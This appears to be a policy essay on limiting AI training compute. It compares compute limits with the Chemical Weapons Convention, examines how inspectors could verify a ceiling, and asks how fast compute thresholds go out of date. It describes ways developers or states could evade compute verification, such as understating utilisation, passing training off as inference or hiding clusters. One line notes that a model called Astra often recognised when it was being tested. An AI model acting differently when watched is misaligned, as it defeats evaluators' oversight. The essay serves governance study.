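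Inspectors can't check the intentions of every factory owner in the world, so the convention lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what governments must declare and where inspectors go. According to the annex, in the copy published by the Parliament of Canada, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Schedule 1 contains the chemicals with the fewest peaceful uses, and countries may make them only in small amounts under strict controls. For chemicals in the other two schedules, NACWC gives the annual quantities above which a plant is open to inspection.

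| Type of chemical | Inspection threshold per year |
|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, chemicals with an asterisk | 10 kilograms |
| Schedule 2, part A, all others | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes |

A plant that makes 15 tonnes of a Schedule 2B chemical for an ordinary product can expect an inspection but has broken no rule, while one that makes 5 tonnes for a weapon has broken the ban even though it is below the inspection threshold. The last row exists because a plant that makes harmless chemicals today may be able to make dangerous ones later. According to NACWC, plants must declare production of unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which are common in nerve and blister agents, above just 30 tonnes.

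The two parts also make up for each other's delays. Before governments can add a chemical to the schedules, they have to weigh matters such as its toxicity and possible use in a weapon, according to NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals*. That review takes time. In 2018, attackers in England used an unlisted nerve agent of the Novichok type, and the member states added that family to Schedule 1 the following year. The agent already counted as a chemical weapon because of its purpose, but the listing made it subject to routine declaration and inspection.

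Of these precedents, this division of work is the most useful for compute. The EU's AI Act also combines a number with a judgement, but both trigger only duties, not a ban. A compute law modelled on the convention would forbid dangerous training at any size and use a threshold to decide which runs officials examine. A developer would then gain little by trimming its training text to stay just below the threshold, because the ban would still apply.

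The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked in at least one respect. Inspectors have verified the destruction of the world's declared stockpile, which WFUNA puts at 72,304 tonnes. That was easier to achieve because most armies had come to regard chemical weapons as unreliable and not worth the trouble, which is not how people generally regard large AI models.

### How compute differs

Speed is closely tied to harm, since a faster car takes longer to stop and hits harder. Compute is tied to danger much more loosely, so a numerical limit on compute will be wrong more often than a speed limit. The objection that a principle doesn't give fair notice is also weaker for compute, at least outside criminal law, because large AI developers, unlike drivers, can consult a lawyer before each decision.

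Comcast could enforce a vague standard because it metered every customer and could afford to lose any one of them. Cloud companies also meter their customers' chips, but losing OpenAI or Anthropic would cost them billions of dollars. Comcast could also safely wait for a second offence because a heavy downloader only slowed the neighbours' connections, whereas the first breach of a compute limit might do irreversible harm.

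A country with too much uranium can dilute the excess or ship it abroad, but reducing a developer's compute after a training run doesn't undo the breach, because the run leaves behind a file that anyone with access can copy. A developer can also exceed a limit much faster. Iran took seven weeks to go from 1 per cent over its uranium limit to 19 per cent over, while OpenAI's whole fleet, if it could work on one job, would need about a day and a half to exceed a 10^25 cap tenfold.

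When one state takes water from the Colorado, less is left for the others, so every state has a reason to measure how much its neighbours take. AI companies have competitive reasons to watch each other, but a rival's secret training run doesn't use up a supply they share. The errors also run in opposite directions. The compact promised more water than the river could supply, whereas a fixed amount of compute tends to produce a more capable model each year.

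Chemicals are the closest comparison to compute, because most uses of both are harmless. But chemists can list the substances that kill people, while an arithmetic operation is the same in a weather forecast as in the design of a toxin. Regulators can separate training runs by their data, as Biden's order did with its lower threshold for biological models, but that covers only dangers they already know about. The Chemical Weapons Convention's general ban also depends on intent, and a company can intend to build a safe model and end up with a dangerous one. A principle for compute would therefore have to forbid unacceptable risks as well as bad purposes, so officials would have to judge what a model might do as well as what its developer wants.

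## Who could tell whether a limit had been broken?

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, using 1,000 H100s for 47 days at 50 per cent utilisation. In one version, its country has signed MIRI's proposed agreement, so the run is twice the allowed 10^24 FLOP. In the other, the country has no ceiling but bans "dangerous" training. A month after the run, an inspector has to work out whether the developer broke the law.

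### Counting the operations

Under the ceiling, the inspector can count the chips, find out how long they ran and read the electricity meter. The chips and the running time give an upper limit on the number of operations:

1,000 × (989 × 10^12) × (47 × 86,400) ≈ 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP

That figure assumes the chips ran at full speed with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the inspector has to infer how much of their capacity the run used. At 50 per cent the total is 2 × 10^24 operations, but at 25 per cent it would only just reach the ceiling. A developer could therefore say that its software was inefficient and the run was legal. The H100 has counters that record its operations, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but Nvidia built them for debugging, so they offer little protection against tampering.

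Two honest inspectors might estimate the utilisation at 40 and 55 per cent, but both would find a breach because the run is so far over the ceiling. If the developer had used only 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, an inspector who estimated 40 per cent instead of the true 50 would have found no breach.

The inspectors also have to decide which jobs belong to the run. Suppose the logs list three jobs that the coalition had approved, each of about 0.67 × 10^24 FLOP. If each job started from the parameters that the previous one produced, most inspectors would add them together. But the second job might have started from scratch and only used text that the first model generated. The European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate such text, so one inspector might add the jobs together, while another might treat them as separate models. More accurate meters wouldn't resolve this disagreement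 about what "a run" means.

### Training a model or serving customers?

The developer could also say that the chips spent those 47 days answering users' requests, which the ceiling doesn't cover. An inspector can't check this by looking at the chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, points out that someone in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools.

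Large-scale training can show from the outside, since its chips must exchange a lot of data with each other and its power use often follows a different pattern from that of serving a model to users. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built software that recognised training from readings such as a chip's power and temperature. It was 98.2 per cent accurate overall, but only 43 to 87 per cent accurate on the hardest disguised cases. They tested it on machines with at most eight data-centre chips, so it isn't clear how well it would work on a cluster of 1,000.

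Such signs are more useful to a cloud company watching ordinary customers than to one government watching another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), MIRI's survey of ways to check compliance, warns that a state with a large budget could easily fake many of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that no published study measures how often power monitoring would misclassify other work as training. An inspector would need to know that error rate before accusing a government on this evidence.

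A ban on all training would be easier to verify. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, contrasts checking that chips only run permitted models with checking that training stays below some number of FLOP. The second is probably harder, but it lets some training continue. Under a total ban, the inspector in this case would only need to show that the chips had trained something, and would not have to argue about utilisation.

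Hardware could also help show whether a limit had been broken. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing models. Two of them, interviewed in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, describe a pause of perhaps ten years. But the millions of chips already in use can do both, so inspectors would still have to watch those.

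### Accounting for every chip-hour

An innocent developer needs a way to prove that it didn't carry out a large run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a method called compute accounting, in which the developer shows that none of its jobs contributed to a forbidden run and that together the jobs account for all the computation its chips could have done.

Gaps in the accounts matter more the longer they last. If the developer can't explain a tenth of what its 1,000 chips could have done in 47 days, the unexplained compute is at most 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the ceiling. Over a year, the same share would be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to hide the whole run.

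Auditors would need almost perfect accounts of the largest users' computing. Based on the Epoch AI estimate given earlier, OpenAI's fleet could complete the 2 × 10^24 run in under 40 minutes if all of it worked on one job. Even if auditors could account for all but 6 per cent of the fleet's work, roughly the error that Dean and Larsen claim for their company disclosures, the missing work would equal about 800 such runs a year. A low ceiling on single runs is therefore very hard to verify inside a large company. A cap on the company's total capacity, or on the share it uses for research, can be verified with much less accurate accounts.

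Governments will also hesitate to let a rival read the records. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, looked for ways to check compliance without revealing what the chips computed. In their scheme, equipment in the developer's data centre would record each job and produce a short string of characters from the record. The string doesn't reveal the record, but the developer can't later substitute a different record that matches it. To have a job checked, the developer would send the full record to a neutral data centre that the governments had built and guarded together. Computers there would confirm that the record matched the string, test whether the job had followed the rules, and release only whether the checks were passed.

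This scheme would catch the run in the example if it covered all the developer's chips. The neutral data centre could establish that the job was training and how many operations it used, without the inspector ever seeing the model. The governments would still have to agree beforehand on what counts as one run.

Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the strings. The first uses confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips that protects data even from the chip's owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that existing versions don't support jobs spread across several chips, so they couldn't yet cover the run in the example. The second adds new hardware to the network that connects the chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a related design, in which taps on the network collect evidence and a secure environment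 repeats some of the calculations.

#### How soon could this work?

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. Some, such as agreements to pool resources, are verifiable today. The group thinks rules about what data centres compute could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. It also concludes that detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices will probably remain very hard to verify, partly because armies won't want anyone to inspect the devices. Research and policy changes made now, it argues, would reduce the cost of later agreements and the security worries about them.

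The group based these conclusions on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It assumed that developers could spread the training of large models across several data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms might quickly make the same amount of compute much more useful. It also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI in secret, and that a treaty might have to cover this secret work too. A scheme that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. But the group's optimism depends on governments wanting verification enough to pay for it, and several parts of the scheme don't exist yet.

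New features on the chips would take longest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips have them. Harack and colleagues think equipment outside the chip might take only several months of focused work. The table draws on both sources.

| What the inspector wants to know | What exists | What still needs work |
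|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Site visits, trade records | A registry of chips, chips that report their location |
| Are they training or serving? | Software that works when the owner cooperates | Software that a hostile state can't mislead |
| How many operations did they perform? | Billing records, developers' own reports | Tamper-proof meters, cryptographic proof of training |
| Do separate jobs form one run? | Logs from a cooperative company | Checks in a neutral data centre |

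Location is probably the easiest of these to improve. A chip can exchange messages with several servers in known positions, and a quick reply shows that it is nearby because signals can't travel faster than light. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. This would help an inspector find the chip but wouldn't show what it is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. In the US Congress, the Chip Security Act would have BIS require such tracking for exported chips. According to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, a House committee approved it by a wide margin and a Senate version went into the annual defence bill.

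Today's laws rely on developers' own figures because, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, no technical means of verifying training exists. A government enforcing a ceiling now would have to use cruder methods. David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who says he isn't an expert, expects in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. It is easy to check that a data centre has no power, but without power it can't serve customers, so better verification tools would make a limit much less disruptive.

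### Chips that nobody declared

The discussion so far has assumed that inspectors know where the chips are. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping misuse of monitored chips, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding undeclared existing chips. They reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that most of the attention had gone to the first task.

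They expect the first two tasks to remain manageable. As a last resort, inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site. New chips come from a concentrated supply chain, in which one company makes the most advanced lithography machines and three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Undeclared chips are harder to find, because a small data centre looks like many other buildings. The table also shows how long each size of cluster would need for the example run.

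| Cluster | Power | Time for 2 × 10^24 FLOP | What someone outside could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Just under 5 days | Cooling equipment far too large for the building |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | 47 days | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | About 15 months | Nothing unusual; it all fits in a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that inspectors could find most sites with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody had tried to hide them. The chances fall sharply for smaller sites. They can't rule out that a government could hide a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

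The figure of 10,000 is less certain than it looks because it comes mainly from one study, in which software searched satellite images for data centres. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample, but the sample included only four smaller sites and the software missed them all. Intelligence agencies may be much better at finding data centres. Purchase records also help, since Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million chips with no known owner.

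*Is a pause enforceable?* (Otto and Koopmanschap, 2026), a post about the paper, says that a pause seems enforceable as long as a forbidden run needs more than about 10,000 H100s. The run in the example needs fewer, since a cluster of 1,000 can finish it in less than seven weeks. In a year, 10,000 undetected H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, 160 times MIRI's ceiling. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set the ceiling at 10^27 FLOP, which the same 10,000 chips would take more than six years to reach. Satellites could therefore help much more with enforcing that ceiling than with enforcing MIRI's, though MIRI chose a low number because it thought a higher one might be too dangerous. For MIRI's agreement to work, governments would have to trace nearly all existing chips soon after signing.

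Koopmanschap and Barten considered only whether enforcement was technically possible. They didn't work out how the United States and China would check each other's efforts, or what would happen after someone found a violation. Measuring precisely doesn't by itself bring a country back into compliance, as the case of Iran's uranium showed.

### What an inspection gives away

Even a method that works may be unacceptable to the country being inspected. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites, and each visit would also be a chance to spy. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two governments never agreed on a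 full ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

Checking compliance with a ceiling on compute can also reveal secrets. To establish that a developer used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, an inspector might look at how many chips the developer has, how they connect and how busy they are. This information could also reveal how fast the country can build up its computing power and which sites do military work. The risk grows as analysis improves, because a rival can store data that looks harmless now and extract more from it later. A government may reasonably prefer a less accurate inspection that reveals fewer secrets, but it then has to accept that some violations will go undetected.

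A government enforcing its own law has an easier job because it can demand records and question staff. If a company rents its chips, its cloud provider will also have a billing record of the 1.1 million chip-hours. MIRI's *Summary* of its survey notes that domestic companies tend to be less willing than states to break the rules, so some of the tools for verifying treaties would be excessive for domestic enforcement. The ceiling in the example would therefore be fairly easy to enforce against an ordinary company today, but very hard to enforce against a government that was helping the company to cheat.

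### The same run under a ban on "dangerous" training

In the second version of the case, the inspector still has to find the run. A cluster of 1,000 chips is just as hard to see when the law contains no number. The search may be harder, because the inspector can't ignore small clusters when a small run can also be dangerous. But the inspector no longer has to estimate utilisation or decide whether three jobs were really one.

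Suppose the developer says the model is for chemistry research, and the inspector finds that its training text included papers on highly toxic compounds. This could be a warning sign, but a model that predicts toxicity needs such papers too. Two inspectors who agree on these facts might still draw different conclusions from them. One might think the developer should have removed the papers, while the other might think the model would be less safe without them.

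The next step is to test the model. Suppose testers ask for a usable weapon recipe 300 times and never get one. If the model actually gave one in 1 per cent of attempts, the chance of seeing none would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

so the test can't confidently rule out a rate of nearly 1 per cent. In a million real attempts, that would be almost 10,000 recipes. This also assumes that real users are no more skilful than the testers and that the model behaves the same way for both. Astra could often recognise a test, so that assumption isn't safe.

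Finally, suppose the testers find that the model saves a trained chemist a few weeks of work but doesn't help a beginner. The inspectors could agree on this and still disagree about whether it makes the training "dangerous", so someone would have to decide how much help is too much.

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) compares this problem to one under a Cold War treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, with an identical first stage. Inspectors told them apart with neutron detectors. They can't get a similar signal from a model's parameters, and researchers who study what happens inside models don't yet have methods that the whole field accepts.

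MIRI says that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. Secure hardware could confirm that the model being tested is the one the company released, which would prevent the company from submitting a weaker one, but it wouldn't improve the test itself.

#### What people inside a company could find out

An auditor can compare a company's records with its promises. If the company promised to test a model for chemical weapons risks before releasing it, an auditor could check whether it did and what the results were. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that frontier AI development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This is most plausible for steps in a process, such as running a test or fixing a fault, but a company could complete every step and still have a dangerous model.

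*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scale with four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the top level, auditors inspect at short notice, take some hardware apart and monitor continuously for deception. The scale's designers say the highest levels aren't yet feasible. An ordinary audit relies much more on the company's honesty.

An embedded evaluator, like those Amodei proposes, can see more. They might read the plan for the chemistry model before training began and ask why the model needed papers on toxic compounds. If the plan included selling recipes for nerve agents, every honest evaluator would call it dangerous. In less obvious cases, the evaluator could still notice that managers had ignored a warning or dropped an inconvenient test. But this depends on the company giving evaluators all the access it promised.

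Whistleblowers can help under either kind of limit. An engineer could reveal an undeclared cluster of 1,000 chips or a test result the company had hidden. But small sites employ few people, and there may be nobody willing to talk, so an inspector can't treat silence as proof of compliance. Harack and colleagues think governments could fairly quickly set up checks based on interviews and human inspectors, but wouldn't make an agreement depend on such checks alone.

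Reviewers of a safety case see the developer's whole argument and the evidence for it. Airlines, oil companies and makers of medical devices already have to produce such cases. A reviewer could point out that the developer had tested the chemistry model only on beginners, or had assumed that nobody would fine-tune it. But the reviewer depends on the same tests as everyone else. If no test can show that the model is safe, the reviewer can only reject the case, which prevents the run only if the law makes the developer wait for approval.

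### Are numbers really easier to check?

The example only partly supports the common assumption that an outsider can verify a number but not a principle. The ceiling of 10^24 is precise, but a foreign government might never learn that the run took place. A precise limit can even mislead people, because declared runs that all stay below the ceiling look like compliance even if undeclared runs exceed it.

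Inspectors can verify compliance with a principle fairly well when they have deep access and agree on what its words mean. Suppose the inspectors in the second country had agreed beforehand that training is "dangerous" if the developer intends to produce weapons, or if it starts without testing the previous model for weapons risks. An evaluator inside the company could check the second condition in an afternoon. The first would take longer to check, but plans, data and staff messages would often settle it. The inspectors could then judge this run more reliably than a satellite analyst abroad could judge whether it broke the ceiling. But this definition narrows the principle, so a run that was dangerous for some other reason could escape it.

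Even when inspectors have equally good access, a numerical limit is still easier to check than a principle. Two inspectors who put utilisation at 22 and 30 per cent would disagree about whether the developer broke the ceiling, but they could rerun part of the job to see who was closer. If they disagree about whether a few weeks' help to a trained chemist is dangerous, more measurement won't settle it, and the law has to specify whose judgement counts. Within one country, that can be a court's or an agency's, but rival states may each insist on their own inspector's answer.

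## How soon does a compute number go out of date, and would another measure last longer?

A compute threshold that inspectors can easily check may still be wrong two years after legislators choose it, for two reasons. Developers spend more on training each year, so more models exceed a fixed threshold. They also find better methods, so they can match an older model with less compute and stay below the threshold.

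Growth in compute and gains in efficiency call for opposite corrections to a compute threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a government that wanted to cover only the most advanced models would have to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP after two years. If methods became three times more efficient each year, a government that wanted to keep covering models with a particular dangerous capability would instead have to lower it to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of more than 200.

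### More models over the line

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the first effect by projecting the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and run length. It then assumes that other models will trail the largest one roughly as they have since 2010, and counts how many will exceed a given figure. The forecast covers only "notable" models, such as those that set a new state of the art or are heavily cited. The first notable model above 10^26 FLOP was probably xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

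| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

The EU's threshold of 10^25 is a tenth of 10^26. In the median scenario the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, so it takes about 18 months to grow tenfold. If smaller runs grow at the same rate, the number of models above 10^25 should reach any given level about 18 months before the number above 10^26 does. That would mean very roughly 60 to 80 models above the EU's threshold by the start of 2027.

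The real counts are probably higher, especially for low thresholds. When Epoch AI made its forecast, it knew of at least 324 models that were likely to exceed 10^23 FLOP, but it considered only 156 of them notable. Developers also often keep their compute secret. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) notes that the public figures for most well-known commercial models are estimates by outsiders. To find models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch looked for any that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to be that large. This approach will become less reliable as training methods improve, because a high score will no longer require a large training run.

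Labels such as "frontier" go out of date just as quickly. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* placed 10^25 FLOP at the frontier and 10^26 above it, though Grok-3 had probably passed 10^26 the month before. By November 2026, David Sacks put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP.

A relative number would avoid some of this. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (Van der Geest, 2025) proposes comparing new models with the best ones of the day instead of with a fixed figure. If a law covered any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, it would apply to about 11 notable models released in 2030 in Epoch's median scenario, which a small agency could probably handle. But a developer planning a run would need to know how much compute its rivals had used. A relative number would also make a poor cap. If developers could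 go 50 per cent beyond the largest run so far, each record would raise the limit for the next one.

### The same model for less compute

The second effect matters more for a cap, because a developer could lawfully build the very model that the cap was meant to prevent. If methods become g times more efficient each year, the compute needed for a model of the same capability after t years is

C(t) = C(0) ÷ g^t

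The standard estimate of g, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is about 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale of capability, gives a main estimate of about 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10. The highest figure in wide use comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The table applies each rate to a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today, using Heim and Koessler's rental price and the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring.

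| Yearly gain | Compute needed after two years | Rental cost | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | $780,000 | About 4.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP | $190,000 | About 13 months |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP | $70,000 | About 5 months |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP | $1,900 | About 4 days |

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites rates of improvement in training efficiency from threefold to 60-fold a year. At the lowest rate, the EU's threshold would be about nine times too high for its original purpose after two years, and the Commission could correct this by amending the number. At the highest rate, almost anyone could train a model that the threshold was meant to cover, and no realistic correction would help.

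### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Ho and colleagues used models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pretraining. MIRI used models from 2023 to 2025 and included the improvements that developers make after pretraining. It also measured catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. A developer that is catching up can learn from the leader's published methods and use distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers. Epoch cites DistilBERT as an early example, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the larger model's training compute.

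Progress is probably slower at the frontier, where developers have no leader to copy, than among those catching up. A government should therefore use the catch-up rate to estimate how soon a dangerous capability will spread after the first company reaches it. If the government is capping training to stop anyone from reaching that capability, it needs the frontier rate, because later developers will have no dangerous model to learn from if the cap works.

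The data are also thin. MIRI grouped models by their score on an index of benchmarks, and in each group drew a line through the models that had used less compute than any earlier one. Some lines passed through only two or three models. The compute needed fell about twofold a year at one capability level and about 30,000-fold a year at another. The median of the lines is 16-fold a year, while an average using the author's chosen weights is nearly 60-fold. The author's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate was between 2-fold and 200-fold.

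One reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depended on two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. If a company wastes compute on a model, the next company to match it will look remarkably efficient. When the author removed both models, the weighted average fell only to 44× per year and the median stayed at 16×. The reader withdrew the claim but still thought the method unreliable. Even so, the reader's own prediction of how much compute a model would need a year later to match a recent DeepSeek model implied a 13-fold gain, which the author also found quite likely.

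More elaborate statistics don't remove the uncertainty. According to Epoch AI, the 95 per cent interval around the threefold estimate runs from 1.5 to 64, so it includes even MIRI's highest figure. The Epoch piece also reports a criticism of one of its author's own models, which assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given time. Dropping that assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. Benchmarks can also mislead, because developers can train a model to do well on tests without making it equally good at real work.

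#### Would a cap slow the ageing?

Some of the measured progress may depend on larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Both help large runs much more than small ones. In one comparison that Epoch describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

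If most progress comes from methods that help only at large scale, a cap that kept training runs small would also go out of date more slowly. Developers would have fewer chances to benefit from these methods, and couldn't easily find out which new methods would help at that scale. A threshold wouldn't have this effect, because developers could keep scaling up.

Relying on this finding would be risky. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the trend by five orders of magnitude to reach the size of modern models. Epoch's author thinks better training data may explain much of the progress instead, and points out that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute. Someone who already has better data can use it in a run of any size below the cap.

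### Compute spent after pretraining

Developers now use more of their compute for reinforcement learning (practice by trial and error) and inference. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the effect on OpenAI's models. Each earlier GPT had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining compute to continue the trend. Epoch estimates that it used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI was short of chips, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

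The largest runs therefore seem to have grown less steadily over this period than the fivefold trend implies. *Data-Centric AI Governance* lists an estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. If Sacks is right about today's models, the largest runs have grown about 45-fold since then, or a little under threefold a year. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that a threshold meant to follow the frontier could rise more slowly than people expected.

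A regulator can still count reinforcement learning. California's number already includes later fine-tuning, and the European Commission's guidelines count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. But a given amount of compute may now produce a much more capable model. Epoch cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, needed roughly a tenth as much training compute to reach a given score on science and mathematics tests. If training efficiency normally triples each year, a single tenfold gain would make a compute number as outdated as about two years of normal progress would.

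Inference is harder to account for in a limit on training compute. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so a million tokens of reasoning about one problem takes 2 × 10^17 operations. A single H100 GPU at 50 per cent utilisation could do this in about seven minutes. A thousand attempts would take it under five days and cost about $140 in rent. If one attempt solved a problem that the model couldn't solve in a short answer, the user would have a more capable system with the same training compute.

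This extra ability can be expensive to use widely. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* looks at how o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, improved with more computation. Each step along the horizontal axis of OpenAI's published charts multiplies the compute, so what looks like steady progress can require enormous increases in cost. The charts don't show whether o1 did much better than brute force, though the essay offers an educated guess that it did.

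For the invented model above, giving a million users a thousand long attempts each would take 2 × 10^26 operations, as much as 20 training runs of 10^25. A limit on the number of chips someone can hold would therefore restrain a company that wanted to sell this service at that scale, but it would do very little to stop a single user from asking one dangerous question.

### Is a rough measure good enough for a first filter?

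Critics such as Hooker had doubted compute thresholds well before reasoning models became common. In 2024, Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that developers already want to use less compute because it costs money, and that a threshold gives them another reason. He pointed to a model from Cohere, a Canadian AI company, that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. People can also merge existing models into a better one with very little new training.

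Ball thought this left governments with two bad choices. If they kept raising the number, it would cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reached the same capabilities with less compute. If they left it alone, it would gradually bring much of the industry under supervision. He favored keeping reporting requirements for the largest runs but addressing risk in other ways, such as through existing law and technical standards for testing.

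His argument about incentives applies better to followers than to leaders. A company that wants to match last year's model will try to do so as cheaply as possible, but one that wants the best model will often use a more efficient method to train a better model rather than a cheaper one. Training compute at the frontier has kept growing despite large gains in efficiency, so a threshold can still be used to identify the leaders, even if they would like to spend less on chips.

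Van der Geest objects to using compute to measure harm at all. The Dutch tax agency's system for detecting benefit fraud needed very little computing power, but it discriminated against minorities and low-income families and led to unjust debt collection and family separations. A compute limit would not have covered it. This is a good reason not to base all AI law on compute, but compute might still help officials find models that could design weapons.

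Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds for that narrower purpose, as a first filter, which Heim and Koessler also want. If tests find no dangerous capabilities in the first models above the threshold, officials can raise it. Without a filter, developers would have to run expensive tests on thousands of models that obviously pose no risk, and many start-ups couldn't afford to.

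Much of the disagreement comes from assuming different purposes for the threshold. A threshold that rises with the frontier can help officials notice when a dangerous capability first appears, provided that it appears first in a very large model. It can't stop the capability from spreading to smaller models, which is Ball's objection. Transformer deliberately leaves that later problem out of its defence and doesn't say whether officials should eventually raise or lower the threshold. To do both, a government would need two thresholds, one that it raises for unfamiliar risks and one that it lowers for a risk that tests have already confirmed.

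The compute threshold also needs to be set below the largest training run. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model at its release, but Josh You of Epoch believes that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Officials who tested only the largest models could therefore miss the most capable one. A threshold at a tenth of the largest run's compute would make this less likely. Transformer also suggests covering any model with capabilities similar to those above the threshold, and admits that this is "a bit of a fudge". This would bring back a standard, but only for models below the threshold.

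A compute cap still goes out of date, because better methods let developers train a dangerous model with less compute. Regulators have to keep lowering the cap to prevent this, and each reduction bans more projects that were legal the year before.

### A limit on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring how well a model predicts text instead of how much compute went into it. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends perplexity as a common measure for the industry. A language model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

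log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to each correct token. A lower score means better predictions. Perplexity is e raised to this score, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's own models, though companies usually keep such scores secret. According to Hindustan Times, the test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the models didn't see in training. The third column below converts each score into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

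| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
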